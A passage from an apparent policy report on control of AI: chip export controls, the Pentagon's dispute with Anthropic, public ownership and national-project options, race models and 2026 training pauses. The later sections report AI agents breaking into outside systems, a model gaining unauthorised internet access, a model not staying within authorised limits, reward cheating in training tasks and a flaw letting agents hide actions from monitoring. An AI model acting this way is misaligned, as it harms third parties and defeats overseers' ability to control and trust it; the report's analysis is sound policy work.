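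It is much less clear that selling China more chips would have kept it dependent on them. China set out to build a complete domestic chip industry years before the 2022 controls, and it built much of that industry with equipment imported while trade was open. When the United States offered the H200, the Chinese government itself limited purchases. China is therefore partly responsible for protecting Huawei's home market, and American sales can't end that protection without Chinese permission.

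The argument is stronger against the mix of controls that the United States chose. Restricting chips creates demand for Chinese ones, while selling the tools to make them helps Huawei and its partners meet that demand. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell only from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2024, and ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue in 2026. Some leading Chinese firms, including a memory maker, could still buy American equipment in late 2025. If the United States wants to keep its chokepoint, the Match Act may matter more than another ban on Nvidia chips. However, ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose sales, and the Dutch and Japanese governments might resist.

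### Tightening, loosening or alternating

The answer depends on what one measures. The table follows what Chinese companies could legally buy and rent.

| Period | Best Nvidia AI chip that China could buy | Renting better chips abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | No restriction |
| October 2022 to late 2023 | H800 | No clear restriction |
| Late 2023 to spring 2025 | H20 | Unclear, but common |
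| Spring to summer 2025 | H20 only with a new licence | Unclear, but common |
| From August 2025 | H20, with 15% to the US government | Unclear, but common |
| From January 2026 | H200, case by case, with a 25% tariff | Unclear, but common |
| From 19 November 2026 | Same rule, but Nvidia has stopped shipping | Licence needed above about 750 H100s per data centre |

The limit on chip performance fell in 2023 and rose sharply in 2025. The controls have mostly expanded in scope, from chips and chipmaking tools to memory and then to rented computing. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the long-term trend a tightening "in fits and starts". That is fair for the scope of the rules, but it makes the policy sound steadier than it was, because in 2025 the same administration restricted the H20, then allowed its export for a fee,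 and then allowed the export of a much better chip for a larger fee.

The American government kept the power to restrict chips throughout this period. Its choice of how much of that power to use depended on trade talks, lobbying and a scandal as well as on judgements about AI. If the defence act passes with the chip bills in it, Congress will take part of that choice away from the president. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* casts doubt on whether this would settle the matter, because the law would have to be carried out under a reluctant president by an export agency that both parties consider short of experts.

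The United States has had weaker control over China's developers throughout. It has made chips scarcer and more expensive for them but has not been able to stop them, and its policy changes have encouraged China to build a second supply chain. If China succeeds, the United States will lose its strongest means of dominating AI, and distributed control will be harder to end. The leaked DeepSeek figures suggest that withholding chips would still hurt China's developers for about three years.

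## Government claims on AI companies: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and plans for public ownership

The American government has far more power over AI developers at home than over those in China. In February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop two restrictions on military use of its models. Yet the company refused, and the two sides were still in court nine months later.

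### The two limits and the ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the undisputed facts.

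Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, had looser rules than the commercial one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

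Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. He also said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can already buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI system could turn millions of these records into a profile of each person.

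The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that one the military relies on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This worry is reasonable, since Amodei is not an elected official. But "lawful" uses could include autonomous weapons, which no American statute bans. A Pentagon directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but a defence secretary can rewrite it. Accepting "all lawful uses" would therefore have left the question of autonomous weapons largely to the Pentagon, unless Congress passed a law.

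On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

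Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade all military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. He signed the designation on 3 March but never used the Defense Production Act. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

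The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of its contract did. According to the company's evidence, the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. A smaller developer, or one that sold mainly to defence companies, might well have given in.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures that month and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

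She also found that Hegseth had misused the first law, section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, which deals with the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael's memo had claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic cannot access models that run on the Pentagon's systems or see what users ask them. Its two limits were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin found no evidence that it would, and ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company.

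However, she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The Pentagon won under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The majority did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none, but held that FASCSA does not require one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic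 does, not why Anthropic does it."

The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This seems to be an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin also considered but found unimportant, because the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The court also thought it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

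Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests and releases new versions. If the ruling stands, a defence secretary could probably exclude any developer whose restrictions he considers a danger to operations. The dissenting judge would have prevented this by reading a requirement of malicious intent into FASCSA too.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that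 the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision as of 20 November.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In court, the Justice Department read section 3252 much more narrowly than Hegseth had in public. It said that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

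The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than five weeks after its own deadline. BBC reporting in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* helps explain the delay. Claude was built into Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, and staff had used it in operations against Iran until the week before. In the spring, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, other parts of the government were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new Mythos model.

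### What each power can compel

Most of the powers in this dispute let the government refuse a product. Only some could force a company to provide one.

| Power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procurement | Buying elsewhere, or insisting on certain terms | The company may decline to sell |
| Section 3252 | Excluding a supplier from sensitive military systems | Requires a risk of sabotage by an adversary |
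| FASCSA | Excluding a supplier from contracts and subcontracts | Requires a reasonable finding of risk, but no bad motive on the D.C. Circuit's reading |
| Export controls | Stopping supply to foreigners | Cannot make a company supply anyone |
| Defense Production Act | Making a company accept government orders and fill them first | Unclear whether it can change the product or its terms of use |
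| Compulsory purchase | Taking property such as data centres and model weights | Needs authority from Congress and fair compensation |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its main provision lets the president require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and to put them ahead of other customers' orders. In 2020 Trump used it to make General Motors give priority to a federal order for ventilators.

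Whether the Act would have covered an order to Anthropic depends on what the government ordered. It would easily have covered an order for Claude Gov on its existing terms, ahead of commercial customers. It would less clearly have covered an order for the same model without the two limits, because the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the rule covers matters such as price and delivery, and shouldn't let a supplier decide military policy.

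The government's case would have been weakest if it had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests. That would have required the company to create a new product, and Anthropic would probably have claimed that the order also violated its freedom of speech. Hegseth decided not to use the Act, so these questions were left unsettled.

The government also faces a practical problem, because it can seize computers and files but can't stop engineers from resigning, and those who stay may work slowly or badly. If the Pentagon feared that a supplier it had quarrelled with might sabotage an update, it would have had even more reason to fear this from a supplier it had forced to work for it.

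In the end, Anthropic and the Pentagon each decided for themselves what to sell or buy. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because Google, OpenAI and xAI had signed contracts with it. People disagree about how well those contracts guard against the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement was "safety theater".

Competition protected Anthropic from compulsion, but it also limited what the company's refusal could achieve. If Anthropic had been the only developer with a sufficiently capable model, the Pentagon would have had much more reason to use the Defense Production Act or ask Congress for stronger powers. Distributed control of AI makes government takeover less likely in this respect, but a developer that pulled far ahead of its rivals would lose that protection.

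### Stakes, charters and compulsory transfer

A government that is a large customer can influence a company through its contracts, but the company can refuse its demands if it has enough other customers. Shares offer more permanent influence, and the rights attached to a stake can matter much more than its size. In 2025 the Trump administration acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with subsidies that Intel had already been awarded. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. That same year it obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which has almost no financial value but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing plants early.

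A 5% government stake in OpenAI would entitle the public to a share of any dividends but bring little control, because OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's board. The stake could still distort policy. Officials would lose public money whenever they delayed an OpenAI product for safety reasons, and Anthropic or Google could reasonably suspect them of favouring OpenAI when awarding contracts or export licences. Equal stakes in every leading developer would remove the favouritism but give the government a reason to keep the whole industry growing.

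A law that moved half the equity of the largest AI companies into a public fund would go much further. Each company could issue the fund one new share for every existing share, halving current owners' stakes. The fund could pay dividends to citizens.

Owning half of a company doesn't always mean controlling it. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with ten votes each, so a fund with ordinary shares could own half the company and still be outvoted. If the fund did have control, the effect would depend on who cast its votes. A fund run by presidential appointees would give the White House a say in every company at once, while independent managers who never voted would leave the executives in charge.

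Such a law would also face a serious constitutional challenge. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken property when it required raisin growers to hand over 47% of one year's crop and 30% of the next, even though the growers might later receive some of the proceeds. Shares are also property, and half of a company's shares is a comparable fraction.

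Congress could try to avoid this problem by paying, but half of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $500 billion. If it called the transfer a tax instead, courts might treat it as a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. That would be almost impossible for an industry concentrated in a few states. A voluntary exchange of shares for loans or electricity would be legally safer, but after the FASCSA ruling, a developer that relied on defence customers might not feel free to decline.

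A federal charter would impose public duties on a company without changing who owns it. American companies usually get their charters from a state, often Delaware, which requires very little of them. National banks get theirs from the federal government, which supervises them closely and can close them. In 2018 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a similar system for all companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. It would have let employees elect at least 40% of each board and required directors to consider the interests of workers and communities.

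Congress could write almost anything into an AI charter, including a ban on the two uses that Anthropic refused, or a duty to supply the military for every lawful use. Either would settle the question by a public vote in Congress instead of private negotiation. But revoking the charter of a company with a billion users would disrupt so many businesses that the threat might not be believable. To enforce the charter, a regulator would also need smaller penalties or the power to replace directors.

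Full government takeovers also have precedents. The federal government took over the railways in December 1917, paid their owners rent, and returned them in 1920. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he couldn't seize it without authority from Congress. After General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the Treasury owned about 61% of the new company, and it had sold all its shares by the end of 2013.

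These cases suggest that government takeover can be temporary, but AI would be harder to hand back. A government that returned an AI company could keep a copy of its models, which it couldn't do with a railway. It might also have used those models in the meantime to make itself harder to remove.

### The argument for a single national project

The most complete form of takeover would merge the leading American developers into one government-led project. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecast that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner thought the companies would join with the government and the cloud providers more or less voluntarily, perhaps through something like defence contracts, once officials understood how powerful AI was becoming.

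By late 2026 no such merger had happened, though Aschenbrenner's deadline had not passed. He was right that national security officials would become much more involved. The government had ordered Anthropic to keep its best models from foreigners, and the military had used Claude in a war. But in its most serious conflict with a developer, the Pentagon expelled the company and signed contracts with several competitors. The White House Accord of September 2026 also left the companies separate. For his forecast to come true, the government would have to change course fairly quickly.

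His strongest argument for a project was security. A company that stores its model weights on poorly protected computers may in effect be giving them to China. The government can vet staff, isolate networks and use its intelligence agencies to watch for spies, and it would have only one target to protect. Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance of losing their weights to spies in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is 67%, compared with 20% for a single project with the same defences.

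But China's spies would then direct all their efforts at that project, where they would have much more to steal. The project would also need thousands of people, some of whom would know about every important advance. Better security requirements for AI companies might provide much of the same protection without a merger.

A single project would also end the race among American developers. A company that delays a worrying model for three months may lose customers to a competitor. A project with no domestic competitor could spend those three months testing, as long as it was far enough ahead of China. It could also pool hardware. According to Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, the five leading American developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Pooling would bring a large but one-time gain, and much of that compute serves customers whom the project would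 have to keep serving or drop.

The third argument is accountability. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of OpenAI, and Congress can question officials under oath and cut off their funding. If AI will determine who wins wars, there is a strong case that elected people should control it.

### Why a single project could be more dangerous

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought tentatively conclude that merging Western AGI projects into one would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. They find the effects on security and on the race with China less clear. With several developers, no small group has sole access to the best AI. If one developer tries to use its models to seize power, the others can offer similar models to the courts, the press and the rest of the government, and they have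 a commercial reason to expose the attempt. A single project would remove these checks, and secrecy would make it harder for Congress to replace them.

The Anthropic dispute gives some evidence for this worry. Lin found that the government had used national security powers to punish a critic. Anthropic could refuse the government's demands, publish its reasons and sue. A laboratory director inside a national project who objected to mass surveillance could do much less, since the president or defence secretary could probably dismiss him, and classification rules might stop him from explaining why. But Lin's ruling also shows that courts can restrain officials. A project set up by law, with independent inspectors and a board that the president couldn't easily dismiss, would be safer than one set up by executive order. It might also be slower, which would weaken the case for having it.

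The usual argument for a national project is that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that, if this is true, a race is extremely dangerous even for the state that is ahead. Its rival might go to war to avoid being dominated. Developers in a hurry would be more likely to lose control of their systems. And if everything went to plan, the winning government would have enough power to undermine democracy at home.

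Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma. Each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, which is not the case in a prisoner's dilemma. The table illustrates this with invented scores, listing the American result first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **The United States races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

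If *p* is the chance that China holds back, the United States' expected score is 4*p* if it holds back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) if it races. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. A large, visible American project meant to win a race would make China less likely to hold back, and might push that chance below one half for both countries, which would lead them to race.

The argument depends on what governments believe about the danger. If American leaders thought they could control superintelligence and deter an attack, they might rate a solo victory at 5 instead of 3. Racing would then be better whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. So Katzke and Futerman's reasoning is persuasive to people who already take loss of control and war seriously. It gives others little reason to hold back, and they are probably the most attracted to a national project.

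There is also an economic objection to a single project. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, has argued since his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should generally be free to try new technologies unless someone can show that they will cause serious harm. On this view, officials can't know in advance which approach to AI will work best, and a single project would commit the country to their guess. The leading model has changed often since GPT-4, which gives this view some support. Developers release improvements quickly because customers can switch to a competitor. A merged project would face that pressure only from China, and companies that relied on it for AI would have no other supplier.

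Thierer's principle is less convincing for dangers that appear suddenly or can't be reversed, because proof of harm may come too late. A government could also limit a project to the few most capable systems and let private companies sell older ones. That would preserve much of the economic benefit, but the boundary would be hard to maintain as the older systems improved, and open-weight models from abroad might soon be better than anything American companies could legally sell.

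An allied partnership could answer some of these objections. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose a model for one in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat began in 1964 as a joint venture between the United States and other countries, mostly allies, to build a satellite communications network. Members voted according to how much they had invested, and the United States started with about 61%. It kept the leading role, while the other members got a share of the profits and some influence over decisions.

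An allied AI project similar to Intelsat would make it harder for one president to misuse the technology, if several governments had to agree on important decisions. It would also give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers of chipmaking equipment a reason to cooperate. But each additional member would bring more people to vet and more systems to defend. China might also see an alliance of its rivals as a greater threat than an American project alone. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. China already has the developers to do the same in AI, so even a successful allied project would probably leave at least two independent powers building frontier models.

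## Voluntary slowdowns by competing companies in 2026

An independent developer can slow down without asking anyone, but it may fall behind a rival that carries on. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, even though they were competing for the same customers and reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. If companies can keep restraining themselves, distributed control is less likely to end in an accident, or in a government takeover after one.

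### How a follower makes the leader careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a team would give up to be the first to build very powerful AI. A team's capability, *c*, is how good it is at building AI. Its safety level, *s*, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

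Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only if its safety level is more than Δ below the leader's level, *s*, so racing is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success. The follower therefore has no reason to race if

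$s - \Delta \le s(1-e)$, which means $s \le \Delta/e$.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but its expected payoff would be no higher than the 0.2 it gets by holding back. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader wins in both cases, but it takes these risks only because it has a competitor.

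Armstrong and his co-authors also varied the number of teams and what each team knows. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and *μ*. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution, so skill matters much more than recklessness when *μ* is high. The table applies their formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 5, two teams | *μ* = 5, five teams |
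|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The average lead is a third of *μ* with two teams and a sixth with five. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams gamble, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

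Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race in this model more dangerous. A team takes more risks when it knows that it is weak or that the race is close, and a team that knows nothing can't tell when either is true. AI developers know a great deal about one another because they publish test scores and can try each other's products. Their race is also close, and no AI system since GPT-4 has kept the lead for 100 days. Taken literally, the model predicts that they would take very few precautions.

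The model is very simple, though, with one race, one winner, and precautions that always slow a team down. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, suggested that developers may need some safety for their systems to work well in the real world. If so, part of *s* would raise a team's score.

### The pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In its new policy, Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This reasoning is close to that of the race model, in which the size of a leader's lead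 limits how cautious it can be.

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each found that its models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. Both companies then paused part of their work, mostly reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for completing tasks.

| Company | What it paused or withheld | How long |
|---|---|---|
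| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside groups' hacking tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
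| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in late September |

OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause: the July break-in, and early evidence that its coming model Astra might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy. OpenAI had already committed in that policy to pausing at this level, so it was partly keeping the kind of promise that Anthropic had dropped five months earlier.

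Anthropic had begun slowing some work before the July incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze all changes to its RL tasks for about a month in April, because its staff were creating tasks faster than they could check them. They found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, such as ways for a model to earn a reward by cheating. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a time.

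After the break-ins, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, and reports that both companies endorsed the letter within hours. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. It may have encouraged them, but OpenAI had started to restrict its models immediately after the break-in.

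Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of development across the industry, and cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. A company can let evaluators in on its own, but the other two steps need the consent of its rivals and of governments.

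OpenAI paused again later that month, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and it closed the routes they found to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. In the meantime, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Withholding a finished model probably costs more than a short pause, since the company has already paid for the training and customers may go elsewhere.

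### Why close rivals paused at all

The pauses are evidence against the race model's bleakest prediction, but they have several possible explanations, some of which would not apply in a more serious case.

The slowdowns set the companies back fairly little. OpenAI's two general pauses in training lasted 25 days in total, about half the seven weeks for which a leading model typically stays ahead, and other research continued. Altman said that the first pause would affect more distant releases but that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Some of the new precautions will be a greater burden over time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to run it.

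Accidents also hurt the developer responsible for them. A company whose agents attack strangers can face lawsuits and lose customers well before anyone builds a superintelligence, which gives it a selfish reason to fix its systems. The race model leaves this reason out, because in it every team suffers equally from a disaster. The reason is weaker when a danger falls mostly on other people or occurs only once.

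The timing also helped, because OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents in the same summer and neither had to pause while the other kept going. If only one had lost control of its agents, it might have found a pause much harder to justify to investors.

OpenAI was under commercial pressure not to pause. Its revenue rose 18% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion that quarter. A follower that hated losing should have seen Anthropic's caution as a chance to catch up. OpenAI paused instead, which suggests that its enmity, in the model's sense, was well below 1.

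But outsiders have to take the companies' word for much of this. Some internet users quoted by 刘 suspected marketing, and one wondered whether other laboratories would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. Outside reviewers can check only what they have access to. In a pilot review, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

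In December 2025 Dasdan wrote in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that voluntary pauses in AI "fail to materialize". By August 2026 that was no longer true. His broader argument holds up better. He describes AI development as a prisoner's dilemma among many companies, with nobody to enforce a deal. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes cooperate anyway, because each can punish a rival that breaks its word. This works only if they are patient and can observe one another, and a company can't punish a rival for a training run it doesn't know about.

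Evaluators inside companies could make pauses observable. In the race model, teams that know each other's capabilities may take more risks, so evaluators have a reason to be careful about what they pass on. An evaluator could confirm that OpenAI had stopped a training run without telling Anthropic how good the unfinished model was. But Armstrong and his colleagues also recognise that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

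### Whether other developers slowed down

When Anthropic disclosed its pauses at the end of August, it was only the second leading developer to do so. PYMNTS contrasted two of the competitors in its headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

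Altman said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. The weakness of acting alone is that the least careful developer doesn't have to join in. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan quotes, called the pauses "a good first step" but wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify across all the leading developers. Anthropic also asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism", though making one lawful is difficult.

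### What antitrust law lets competitors agree

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts normally treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. Executives can go to prison for such deals, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to release no new model for six months, a customer could argue that they had agreed to stop competing.

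Good intentions would be a poor antitrust defence for companies that agreed to slow AI development. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement to restrict research rather than sales can also be challenged. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. Slowing that technology had harmed the public, whereas a pause in AI might protect it, but the law gives companies little room to make that judgement together.

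Competing companies can still lawfully announce pauses independently, and each can take account of what its rivals have already done. Pausing becomes legally risky if they exchange promises, or if one offers to stop on condition that another does. Companies can also lobby together for a law, as OpenAI and Anthropic in effect did by endorsing the employees' letter.

Shared safety standards are usually easier to defend in court than a shared timetable. If the companies agreed to test whether each new model could escape from a sealed computer system, and to release only models that passed, courts would probably weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The agreement would be harder to defend if the leading companies designed a test that only they could afford. A common test might slow everyone considerably, but each company could still release its model as soon as the model passed.

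The government can give companies more protection from antitrust law. The Justice Department can tell them in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, though this doesn't stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, but in principle the Act could also help Anthropic and its rivals slow down together. The government would first have to decide that a slowdown served national defence, and the president has said repeatedly that he doesn't want one.

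Congress could remove the problem by requiring a pause or a safety test, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

### The White House Accord

President Trump chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, he and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

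The signatories agreed to four layers of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies' representatives on 3 December and set dates for these layers.

| Layer | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Companies announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
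| An internal team that checks the controls | 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor | Companies hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | Companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Public companies control their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, staff who test them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from both the staff and the auditor. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the Accord for the government and used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates those companies.

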